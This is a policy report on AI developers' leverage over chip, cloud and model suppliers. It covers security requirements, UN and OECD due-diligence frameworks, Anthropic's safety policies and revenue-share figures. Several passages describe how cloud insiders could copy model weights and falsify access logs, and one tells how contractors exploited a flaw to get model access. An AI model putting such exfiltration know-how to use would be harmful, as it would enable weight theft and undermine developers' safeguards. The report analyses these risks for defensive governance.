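# Measuring AI Developers' Influence over Their Compute and Model Suppliers

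## What AI developers buy from others and what they need those suppliers to do

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models or builds products on top of them. Few developers own all the equipment they use. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together in a data center. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers often rent this equipment because it costs so much to build. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run their models on other companies' machines. Some developers also rent the model, sending their users' questions to a system that another company trained.

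Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer that rents its machines stores its most sensitive file on hardware that other people maintain, so it can keep some of its safety promises only if those people help protect the file.

### One training run

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, on about 100,000 Nvidia chips over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Oracle, a cloud company, confirmed in a November 2026 statement that the training took place on a campus in Abilene, Texas. At least five other companies were involved in that campus.

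Nvidia designed the chips and writes the low-level software that runs them. When someone finds a flaw in that software, customers stay exposed until Nvidia publishes a fix and someone installs it. A developer can take over part of Nvidia's role by designing its own chips. AI Central reported in *Held At The Door* that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled a chip that OpenAI designed in June 2026. The chip is for answering users' requests, not for training.

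Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. Most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. *Anthropic IPO*, in Financial Express, reported that Anthropic named this concentration as a risk in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. TSMC never handles model weights, but it could deliver chips late or faulty. In principle, someone could also tamper with a chip during production, and a developer would find that very hard to detect. A developer that buys or rents Nvidia chips usually has no contract with TSMC that would let it ask about these risks, because TSMC's customer is Nvidia.

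Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Most of a developer's worries concern the company that owns the chips. Its technicians have access to the machines, so one of them might copy the developer's model weights. Its engineers build the barriers that keep one customer out of another's files, and if they build them badly, a break-in at one customer can spread to others. They also install patches, and may be slow to do so. They are likely to be the first to notice an intruder, and their managers decide whom to tell. How Oracle and OpenAI divide these tasks at Abilene is not public.

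The cloud companies that do this work are of two broad kinds. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic rents from both. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda among its suppliers, alongside the three hyperscalers.

Oracle leases the Abilene buildings from Crusoe, a data center developer that built them on a campus owned by another company, Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. A building's owner often controls entry and runs the power and cooling. Sources told The Business Times for *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* that winter weather in early 2026 disabled some of Abilene's liquid cooling equipment and buildings went offline for days.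 Such an outage causes delays, while a guard who lets in the wrong visitor could lead to the theft of model weights. OpenAI is two steps removed from the buildings' owner, since Crusoe answers to Oracle.

### One user's request

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company types a question into a claims program. The program's maker has no model of its own and buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The question goes to the program's maker and then to Amazon, where a machine holding a copy of Claude's weights generates the answer. This route is ordinary, since Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

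Amazon supplies Anthropic here, and Anthropic supplies the program's maker. Anthropic deals less directly with Claude's users when it sells through a cloud. It told investors that customer identity checks vary by sales channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users, NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The program's maker worries instead that the model may change. If Anthropic retunes or replaces Claude without warning, the maker's tests of how it handles, for example, medical details or attempted fraud no longer describe the model in use. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Charles Radclyffe, who runs a software company, advised buyers to ask what notice they will get before major model changes. A model can also become unavailable. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software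 firm Avantra, recalled in the same article that in the summer of 2026 the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and that it could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone. Moving to another model is seldom easy, because a product built around one model's quirks may be expensive to adapt, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*.

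### Six safety requirements

A safety requirement is a security or safety practice that the developer wants a supplier to follow. Developers' contracts with their big cloud suppliers are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot list what Oracle or Amazon has agreed to. However, OpenAI publishes a standard set of terms for its suppliers, the *Supplier Security Measures* (2025). These terms protect any information that a supplier receives from OpenAI in the course of its work, which is broad enough to include model weights. We don't know whether the largest suppliers have signed them, but they give a fair idea of what a developer wants.

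| Safety requirement | OpenAI's published term | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the supplier's own people from copying the weights | Encrypt stored data, control entry by badge, escort visitors, run video surveillance day and night | Partly alone: it can encrypt the stored file with its own keys. It can only ask for guarded machines |
| Keep other customers out | Separate OpenAI's data from all other customers' data | Partly alone, by renting whole machines or whole sites. It can test the barrier from its own side, but cannot see the supplier's internal network |
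| Patch quickly | For online services, fix serious flaws within 60 days of discovery, or promptly explain the remaining risk and what reduces it | Alone for software that it installs itself. It can check some of the supplier's versions from outside and must ask about the rest |
| Report breaches | Give written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware | Only ask |
| Announce changes | Give notice before material changes to infrastructure or security | Only ask for the notice. With a rented model, it can check for changes afterwards by repeating a fixed set of test questions |
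| Bind sub-suppliers to the same rules | Sign written agreements at least as strict | Only ask, though it can demand the names of critical sub-suppliers |

Two of these deadlines are weaker than they appear. The 48 hours begin when the supplier becomes aware of a breach, so a supplier that monitors its systems poorly may never have to give notice. A supplier that misses the 60-day deadline can still comply by explaining why the risk is tolerable.

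OpenAI also reserves the right to inspect a supplier's records and facilities, with reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends. It can demand audit logs, and it requires a yearly review by an independent auditor. Rights like these let a developer check whether suppliers do some of what it asks, though imperfectly, because the supplier keeps the logs and runs the cameras.

In November 2025, a public argument began over how far a developer can check that its suppliers meet the first requirement in the table. Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as safe as its compute provider makes them. Habryka inferred that many ordinary data centers hold copies of Claude's weights, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the model in many regions. A senior executive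 at one of these companies who wanted the weights could have staff physically access a machine and falsify the access logs. Anthropic would be unlikely to detect this even with its own cameras, because it has little means of confirming which machine a camera is pointing at. Encrypting the stored file gives little protection, because on ordinary hardware the weights must be readable in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted even against the machine's operator, would reduce this risk, but Habryka noted that data centers had not yet adopted most of the measures Anthropic recommends for it.

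Anthropic had committed in its policy on catastrophic risks to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka concluded that it was probably violating that commitment. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud and that he could not discuss specific partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the policy already excluded "sophisticated insiders", including people at a cloud company with the relevant access. Habryka also thought that a competent team with physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty, while the Anthropic employee guessed that people without authorized access would find it quite hard.

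Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and Anthropic (2026) has since replaced the policy in question. The dispute is still instructive because no outsider could settle it. Clinton's assurance may well be right, but proving it would require details of contracts and data centers that Anthropic will not discuss.

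### Leverage, control, dependence and proxies

When a developer can only ask, the outcome depends on its leverage, or influence, meaning its ability to change what another company does. Leverage differs from control, which is the power to decide a matter without the other company's agreement. Suppose a developer rents a third of a small cloud company's chips and wants serious flaws fixed within 14 days, but the company usually takes 60. The developer has leverage if it can get the company to speed up, and it has control over patching if it may install the fixes itself without asking anyone.

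Dependence is how much a company would lose if the relationship ended, given its alternatives. The cloud company depends heavily on the developer if nobody else would rent those chips, and hardly at all if other customers are waiting for them. An outsider may know the figure of one third without knowing whether other customers are waiting. Anyone who judges the developer's leverage by that figure is using an easily observed quantity as a proxy for dependence, which is harder to observe. The figure is the same in both cases, although the developer has much more leverage when nobody else would rent the chips.

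An AI developer can control how a data center is designed without owning it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank is building a data center in Milam County, Texas, that SoftBank's side will own, while OpenAI decides how to group the chips and how to design the cooling, racks and power supply.

### One company in several roles

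A developer's supplier is often also its investor, distributor or competitor. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts AI companies into those that supply inputs such as money, chips and cloud services, those that build and run AI systems, and those that use them, and notes that one company can belong to several groups. Amazon and Google both do. They have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and develop models that compete with Claude. According to Reuters, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such ties could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power.

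Amazon's and Google's roles give them conflicting incentives. As investors, they would lose money if a thief took Claude's weights, and as distributors they would lose fees. As rivals, they might gain from seeing the weights, or just from observing how Anthropic uses their hardware. A compute provider has billing records and basic data on hardware use. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much computing the customer has used, without reading any code or data. A rival that rents out the machines could therefore learn a good deal about a developer's plans without breaking into anything.

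The rocket company SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, is an even clearer case. In a May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), it disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while renting capacity there to Anthropic, under agreements that either side could end on 90 days' notice.

Suppliers also have ties to one another that the developer does not control. When Oracle and OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene in early 2026, sources told The Business Times, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it try to attract Meta as the new tenant, so that the buildings would use Nvidia's chips rather than AMD's. Microsoft eventually took over the project, Fortune (2026) reported, so Crusoe now builds for two competing AI companies side by side.

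OpenAI can forbid this sort of thing when it hires small contractors. Under its *Professional Services Security Measures*, a subcontractor's staff may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves in writing. Crusoe and Oracle seem unlikely to accept such a rule, and outsiders cannot look up which rules suppliers of that size did accept. A supplier can also agree to patch within 60 days and then take 90, so a signed contract does not tell a developer whether the supplier will do what it asks.

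## How standards and AI developers judge leverage over a supplier

Clothing brands and mining companies had to work out how far they could change their business partners' conduct long before AI developers did. The best-known guidance for them is the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which sets out what a company should do when its own activities, or those of a company it deals with, harm people. The principles are not law, but later standards follow the same approach, including the OECD's February 2026 guidance for AI companies.

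### What the UN expects of companies

Under Principle 19, a company's duties depend on its part in a harm and on how much leverage it has. A company that causes harm should stop, and one that contributes to harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. The UN finds it harder to advise a company that did nothing to bring about a harm but whose product is directly linked to harm done by a business partner. An AI developer would be in roughly that position if a careless technician at its cloud company let criminals copy a model and they used it to hurt people. The developer would arguably be a contributor if it had pressed the cloud company to open the site before the locks and cameras worked.

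The UN defines leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. Shift, a nonprofit that advises companies on the UN's principles, defines it more broadly in *Using Leverage in Business Relationships to Reduce Human Rights Risks* as the ability to influence the behavior of others. The difference matters because much of what AI developers want from suppliers goes beyond avoiding wrongdoing. A cloud company that fixes serious flaws within 60 days isn't doing anything wrong, so a developer that wants them fixed within 14 is asking for extra care. The developer can't count on regulators, journalists and other customers to apply the same pressure, as a clothing brand often can when it finds children working in a supplier's factory.

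According to the UN's commentary on the principle, a company that has leverage should use it. If it lacks leverage, it should try to gain some, for instance by helping the partner improve its skills, offering incentives or joining forces with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would itself do harm. In AI, for example, a developer that moves from a well-guarded cloud to a poorly guarded one makes its weights easier to steal.

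A company may stay in a "crucial" relationship even without leverage. A relationship is crucial if the partner provides something essential to the company's business and no reasonable alternative source exists. A company that stays must be able to show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm, and must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave.

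An interpretive guide from the United Nations arranges this advice in a grid, by how much leverage a company has and how crucial the partner is. A company with leverage over a partner that is not crucial should try to fix the problem and take steps to leave if it can't. A company with no leverage over a crucial partner should look for some, and if it finds none, either consider leaving or stay and document its efforts. Many relationships in AI are with crucial partners. Nvidia is an obvious example, and a cloud company that runs most of a developer's chips may be another.

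The grid treats leverage and cruciality as independent, but they probably aren't. Threatening to leave is one of the main ways to press a supplier, and the threat isn't credible if both sides know the customer has no alternative. A developer in a crucial relationship therefore needs another source of leverage, perhaps a contract right or the supplier's concern for its own reputation.

The UN's procedure also takes time, because a company presses, waits, presses harder and finally leaves if nothing improves. That suits harms that go on for years, such as unsafe working conditions. The UN notes in the guide that often only an actual abuse reveals the risk of another. Theft of model weights does not fit this pattern, because a thief needs to succeed only once, and a developer that learns from the theft that its supplier ignored the pressure cannot recall the copies.

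Other parts of the guide suit AI developers better. The UN counts whether people can undo a harm as part of its severity, and it tells companies not to discount a severe harm because it is unlikely. It also advises a company considering a partner with a bad record to first judge whether it can prevent a repetition in its own business, and to secure the leverage to do so through the contract or by other means. If it can't, it should not work with that partner. An AI developer that applied this to compute would find out how a cloud company responds to its safety requirements before signing anything, while it could still take its order elsewhere.

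### The seven factors in the UN's guide

The same guide lists seven factors that leverage may consist of. The left-hand column below shows these factors, and the other columns apply each one to a developer that rents chips from a cloud company.

| Factor in the UN's guide | For a developer that rents chips | What outsiders can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control over the other company | Rare. A developer seldom owns or runs its cloud company | Large shareholdings, but seldom who decides what inside a data center |
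| Terms of the contract | Patching deadlines, inspection rights, notice of breaches | Little. Most of these contracts are secret |
| Share of the other company's business | The fraction of the cloud company's revenue that the developer pays | Sometimes a figure or a range, from documents for investors |
| Ability to offer incentives | Future orders, good publicity, or engineers who help improve security | The size of some orders, but rarely the conditions attached |
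| Effect on the other company's reputation | Hosting a famous model may attract customers, and losing it over a security dispute would look bad | A rough impression from the news |
| Ability to influence other companies | Getting other developers to ask for the same measures, for instance through an industry association | Joint statements, but not private talks |
| Ability to involve governments | Persuading a regulator to require a practice or inspect for it | Public lobbying and new rules |

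Under the UN guide, leverage may reflect one or more of these factors, but the guide doesn't weight them. Suppose a developer provides 40% of a neocloud's revenue but has no right to inspect its buildings, and provides 3% of a hyperscaler's revenue but can inspect its buildings at any time. An analyst could cite the guide to conclude that the developer has more leverage over the neocloud, based on share of business, or over the hyperscaler, based on contract terms. Merger and accounting rules contain sharper tests of whether one company can influence another, but they were written with investors in mind more than customers.

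The list includes two proxies that people often use for leverage, share of business and contract terms, but not the length of the relationship. The closest factor is the prospect of future business, which a new customer can also offer. The list also omits the company's own ability to leave, which the UN considers only when it asks whether the relationship is crucial. Someone who used only the seven factors could therefore overrate the leverage of a large customer that has no other supplier.

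The list also mixes leverage with control. Control over one task is little evidence of control over the others. For example, a developer that can install patches itself may still have to persuade the cloud company to notify it promptly of a break-in.

According to the guide, a contract that requires good conduct increases a company's leverage, but the promise means less if the company had no reasonable evidence that the partner was both willing and able to keep it. For example, a neocloud that badly needs its first big customer might sign every security clause a developer proposes but lack the staff to carry them out. The UN also advises companies to involve the people responsible for human rights before the terms are final, because the terms can make later problems easier or harder to deal with.

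The guide's chapter on taking action ends with questions for companies to ask themselves, including how they assess their leverage in business relationships, but the guide gives no worked method for answering that question. The UN does ask companies to measure results. Under Principle 20, they should track whether their response to a harm is working, using both numbers and qualitative evidence from sources inside and outside the company.

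A developer could use such tracking as a rough test of leverage. It might record how long a cloud company took to fix serious flaws before and after the developer asked for fixes within 14 days. If the average fell from 60 days to 20, that would be some evidence that the request had an effect, although the cloud company might have sped up for its own reasons. The method works for frequent events, but it isn't much help in predicting how a supplier would handle a serious break-in, because few relationships will include more than one or two.

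### How the OECD tells AI companies to use leverage

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies this approach to the AI industry. Step 3.2 deals with harms that a company's business partners cause, whether those partners supply chips, build models or use them. The OECD wants developers to use their leverage over careless cloud companies, and cloud companies to use theirs over developers whose models do harm.

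Suppliers have more immediate leverage over buyers than buyers have over them. The OECD suggests that after a sale, the seller can restrict services the AI system needs to run, such as updates or servers. A cloud company can do this to a developer, and a model developer can do it to a firm that builds on its model.

A buyer can use several other means on the OECD's list:

- raising the matter with the supplier's operational staff, senior managers or board
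- writing its expectations into the contract
- making long-term contracts and future orders depend on the supplier's performance
- asking regulators and policymakers to step in
- telling the supplier, publicly or privately, that it may leave

A developer that wanted faster patching could start with the cloud company's security team and go to its chief executive if that failed. It could also offer to rent a second building next year if the company meets the 14-day deadline in the first. The offer gives the company a reason to comply only while the second order is still open, so a developer that signs for everything at once gives up this leverage.

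A company that lacks leverage should build it, again through contact between senior managers and through support and incentives. Support may mean training the supplier's staff or strengthening its management systems, with measurable targets and dates. The OECD also recommends that companies look at their own purchasing, because the way they buy hardware or software may make it harder for the supplier to do what they want. For example, a developer that insists on tens of thousands of chips running within weeks may leave the cloud company too little time to vet its technicians. In that case, the easiest way to get better security would be to accept a later start.

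When a supplier does not publish how it checks for risks, the OECD suggests confidential arrangements between the supplier and its customer, or disclosure to a trusted industry body. This would suit data centers, whose operators have good reason not to publish their defenses, but it would not help outsiders judge the developer's leverage.

Companies can also pool their leverage, through industry associations or by going to governments together. Five developers that each rent 10% of a cloud company's chips would together account for half its business. But the OECD says companies must obey competition law whenever they use, build or pool leverage. Developers compete with one another, so if they jointly threatened to stop buying from a cloud company, a court might see an illegal boycott. A common security standard that each developer puts into its own contracts seems safer. The OECD does not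 say in Step 3.2 which kinds of cooperation are allowed, so a cautious company lawyer may advise against anything that looks like joint pressure.

The guidance's only example of pooled pressure with figures concerns investors. Since 2022 the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has approached 44 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of digital firms, most of which had no public principles for their use of AI. The OECD credits the coalition with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles, which brought the total in 2023 to 47 of 150. This is weak evidence that pooling would work for AI developers. Public interest in AI rose sharply in those years, so some of the 14 might have published principles anyway. Publishing principles also costs far less than rebuilding a data center's access controls.

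Step 3.2 of the OECD guidance provides no way to measure leverage. The OECD tells companies what to do if they lack "sufficient leverage" but gives no test for what is sufficient. The guidance's glossary uses the word "leverage" when explaining how companies should treat risks but has no entry for it. The OECD does ask for indicators in the plans that a company and its supplier draw up to correct a problem, but these measure how far the supplier has improved rather than the company's leverage.

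The OECD says that a company's efforts should be proportionate to its circumstances, including its leverage. A developer can therefore defend a weak response by saying that it had little leverage, and outsiders have no agreed standard for disputing that claim. The duty to try to build leverage narrows this excuse, but outsiders would find it almost as hard to judge how seriously a company tried.

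There is a case for not scoring leverage at all, because one number for the whole relationship would hide differences between requests. A developer may well get a cloud company to patch faster, because that takes the company little effort, and still fail to get its own inspectors into the building, because other customers would object. Shift makes the related point that even a customer with a dominant commercial position faces many questions about which forms of leverage will work and how to use them. A measure would probably be more useful if it applied to one safety requirement at a time.

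### Control points and suppliers that nobody can leave

A large developer has too many direct and indirect suppliers to examine each of them closely. The OECD suggests concentrating on "control points", the places in a supply chain where a company can see the most or have the most effect. A control point is typically one of relatively few companies that deal, directly or indirectly, with many others, and it is or soon will be subject to regulation and audits. The OECD's examples for AI are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models and very large online platforms. It does not name cloud companies, although the hyperscalers seem to fit the description.

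The company checks whether the control point is vetting its own business partners. If it is, the OECD says, this provides "some comfort" that somebody has found and reduced the risks, and the company need not examine every other firm in detail. The company's contracts can require suppliers to identify the control points behind them and require those control points to meet its expectations. It can also share supplier information confidentially with other companies or join an industry-wide scheme. For example, a developer that rents Nvidia chips from Oracle could ask Oracle to find out what Nvidia does to detect tampering during production at TSMC.

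How reassuring this is depends on what the control point checks for. A chip company may examine its suppliers carefully for forced labor but never ask how they protect the software inside a chip. The regulations the OECD cites as examples have the same limit. They are European laws on online platforms, AI systems, and human rights and the environment in supply chains, and none is mainly about how a cloud company protects a customer's files. A company could do well in an audit under one of these laws even if its technicians can copy model weights.

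A control point is also likely to be hard to influence. Each of its many customers may account for a small part of its sales, and customers can't easily go elsewhere because it has few rivals. The OECD's advice on ending relationships acknowledges that only a handful of companies are essential sources of supply at some stages of AI development, and that these may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". It names semiconductor manufacturers and the developers of general-purpose AI. The insurance software firm that rents Claude through Amazon may therefore find it as hard to change suppliers as a developer that needs Nvidia's chips.

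Disengagement from a supplier is a last resort. A company may consider it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when it sees no feasible way to reduce the harm, or when the harm is severe enough to warrant leaving. If the supplier is improving or has a realistic prospect of improving, the OECD often prefers the company to stay. It adds that AI supply relationships constantly change and that the full effects of leaving them need more research.

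A company that cannot leave a supplier should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the supplier, and reconsider if circumstances change. The OECD suggests that the company may also benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying and how it is trying to use its leverage. Only the public explanation seems likely to put any pressure on the supplier, and a developer would have to be willing to criticize a company its business depends on. The internal record is still useful because, if a second source of chips appeared, the developer would know which problems to raise with its current supplier and which promises to demand from the new one.

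### What Anthropic says about its suppliers

Standards make recommendations, but each company decides what to promise. Anthropic keeps the current and earlier versions of its safety policy online, so outsiders can see how its promises about other companies' premises have changed.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, covered "third-party environments" under both misuse of its models and theft of their weights. In both cases, the company promised to document how its models would meet the required standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It would send this documentation to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and review its safeguards at least once a year. If Anthropic could neither show that it met the standard nor put in place equally good temporary measures, it would restrict the model's release and further development.

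This promise required Anthropic to show that the weights were safe on a partner's machines, whether through influence, technical control or the choice of a careful partner. In some ways that is better than a promise about leverage, which is only a means to that outcome. But the clauses did not explain how Anthropic would judge whether a partner would do its part. Using the sanction would also have hurt Anthropic, since nearly half of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google.

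Anthropic had described its security plans in more detail in October 2024, while saying that the description was not binding. It intended to audit its cloud environments regularly, scan outside software before using it, and buy employees' computers directly from manufacturers it had vetted. Most of the measures it listed don't require a cloud company's agreement. The audits come in a passage about mistakes in configuring cloud services, so they appear to cover how Anthropic sets up its own accounts, and nothing there suggests that its auditors would inspect Amazon's buildings.

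The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains neither the clause on third-party environments nor any method for assessing influence over a supplier. The nearest provision requires the officer responsible for the policy to review major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. A large agreement to rent chips would presumably count as major. The policy gives no criteria for the review.

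Anthropic may still ask as much of its partners as it did before it dropped the clause. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy because it thought detailed lists of controls had proved too rigid, and the new text commits it to maintaining or improving its existing protections. Those may include the old rule on partners' environments, but an outsider can't tell from the policy.

Anthropic also publishes its position in other documents, so a gap in its voluntary scaling policy does not show that the company is silent on the subject. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) introduces a separate framework, which California law requires Anthropic to publish. It covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

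The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports describe the company's safeguards and how well they work, so they are a natural place to discuss suppliers. But Anthropic says it will remove some sensitive information before publication, including details about organizations it works with, and it accepts confidentiality terms in contracts as a reason for doing so. Outside reviewers are to see almost everything, and they may be the only outsiders who learn how Anthropic judges its cloud companies. However, the policy guarantees an outside review only if a report covers extremely capable models and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

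The reports do discuss some suppliers when things go wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such passage. A few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for things outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes, though the route had been open for several weeks. It needed no leverage over the firms because it could shut off access to its own models, but it could not similarly lock a cloud company's technicians out of their employer's building.

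Anthropic's position is similarly strong with the organizations that test its models before release. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after incidents in third-party environments the company made a request of every organization that tests certain pre-release models, under the heading of best practices for external partners. These testers need Anthropic's models to do that work, so they have a strong reason to agree. Amazon and Google would risk far less by refusing. A developer's success in setting rules for testers or contractors is therefore poor evidence of what it could get from its compute suppliers.

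Most of what Anthropic has said about those suppliers in particular came out in its public argument with Habryka. Anthropic gave a general assurance that its protections apply in every cloud. One employee also had the impression that the company had vetted its partners' security controls, but did not know all the details. Neither statement covered how Anthropic decides whether a partner will keep its agreements. Habryka, an outsider, inferred that the weights are probably not safe from those partners, and the employee disputed this.

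The two also disagreed about how many people fell under the policy's exception for "sophisticated insiders". Habryka thought the employee's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while Habryka and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee replied that far fewer people at partners had authorized access, and promised to push for clearer wording. The July 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry eventually protect its models against "malicious employees and other insiders", but does not specify whether these include a cloud company's staff. If they do not, a developer could meet the recommendation without any influence over the people who maintain its machines.

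Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains no score, threshold or proxy for influence over suppliers, and neither do the third-party clauses of the version before the rewrite. This finding applies only to Anthropic. Other documents could treat the matter differently, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, any further rules in developers' supplier codes, and the security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

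Anthropic uses something close to a proxy for influence when it chooses outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. It intends to avoid teams that owe all their income and standing to work for AI developers like itself, because they might write what the company wants to read. The same reasoning leads people to expect a cloud company to obey its biggest customer. However, the rule excludes only total dependence, and Anthropic does not say what share of revenue would concern it.

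## Share of a supplier's revenue, orders and capacity

A customer's share of its supplier's business is the easiest to quantify of the seven factors in the UN's guide. Different ways of calculating it can give widely different results for the same two companies. People usually mean one of four ratios.

| Ratio | Formula |
|---|---|
| Revenue share | What the developer pays the supplier in a period ÷ the supplier's total revenue in that period |
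| Backlog share | What the developer has contracted to pay and the supplier has not yet earned ÷ the supplier's total backlog on the same date |
| Capacity share | Chips or megawatts that the supplier provides to the developer ÷ all the chips or megawatts that the supplier runs on the same date |
| Reverse ratio | Computing that the developer gets from the supplier ÷ all the computing that the developer uses |

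Revenue share, backlog share and capacity share are all forms of buyer share, and each is a proxy for how much the supplier depends on the developer. The supplier's share of the developer's purchases is a proxy for how much the developer depends on the supplier. A developer that provides 40% of a cloud company's revenue seems powerful, but less so if it gets 90% of its computing from that company.

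The numerator and denominator of a ratio must cover the same period. Backlog causes the most mistakes, because it can include ten years of payments, and dividing that total by one year's revenue produces a meaningless number.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ended September 30, 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft's revenue for the quarter was $92.3 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, so OpenAI accounted for almost 11% of it. OpenAI's share as a cloud customer is smaller, because the $10 billion also includes the percentage of its own sales that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. Microsoft does not report the two amounts separately.

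The result also depends on which part of Microsoft is measured. Azure, its cloud business, brought in $33.2 billion that quarter. If all $10 billion had been cloud fees, OpenAI would have accounted for 30% of Azure's revenue. The true figure must be lower, but the managers who run Azure's data centers, whom a developer has to persuade about patching, probably have more to lose from OpenAI's departure than the 11% figure suggests.

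OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is much higher than its share of Microsoft's revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog, or about $281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Sales of Xbox games and Windows laptops count toward revenue but not the commercial backlog, and businesses that pay for cloud services monthly add little to the backlog. Microsoft's backlog had grown to $677 billion by the end of September 2026, and OpenAI's share may have changed since the end of 2025.

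The reverse ratio, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's computing, can only be approximated from OpenAI's spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. This fraction is inexact because the payments may include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales and the total includes salaries. OpenAI has since made more use of other suppliers, such as Oracle.

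OpenAI's 45% share of Microsoft's backlog suggests that losing OpenAI would seriously hurt Microsoft, which the 11% revenue share alone would not show. The payments of 2025 suggest that OpenAI would also find it very hard to leave. Revenue share is probably the better guide to what is at stake in a safety requirement that Microsoft must carry out this year, while backlog share matters more for a request about data centers that Microsoft has yet to build.

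### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement for its share sale, on October 26, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the amounts and terms. The yearly averages below spread each amount evenly over its term, except for SpaceX's, which is twelve times the monthly fee at full delivery. Actual payments will start lower and rise as suppliers deliver more machines.

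| Supplier | Amount in the October 26 S-1 | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
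| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion |

Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, Google and Amazon have similar totals, but at full delivery SpaceX would receive more than three times as much per year as Amazon. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, while those for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums. Anthropic can cancel most of the SpaceX deal at short notice, but very little of the others.

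Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud averages $16 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue, which was $30.7 billion in the latest quarter, or about $123 billion a year. Dividing the whole $114.5 billion multi-year commitment by one year's revenue would give 93%, which would make Anthropic almost Google Cloud's only customer. The 13% figure is only an illustration, because it compares future payments with current revenue, and Google Cloud's revenue includes office software subscriptions. The same method gives about 2% of Microsoft's total revenue.

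Figures from different versions of the filing can't be combined either. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. The draft listed $31.4 billion for Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit. A month later both figures were 43% higher, while Amazon's had not changed. Anthropic then amended the public version, and the Google commitment rose to about $121 billion on November 2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

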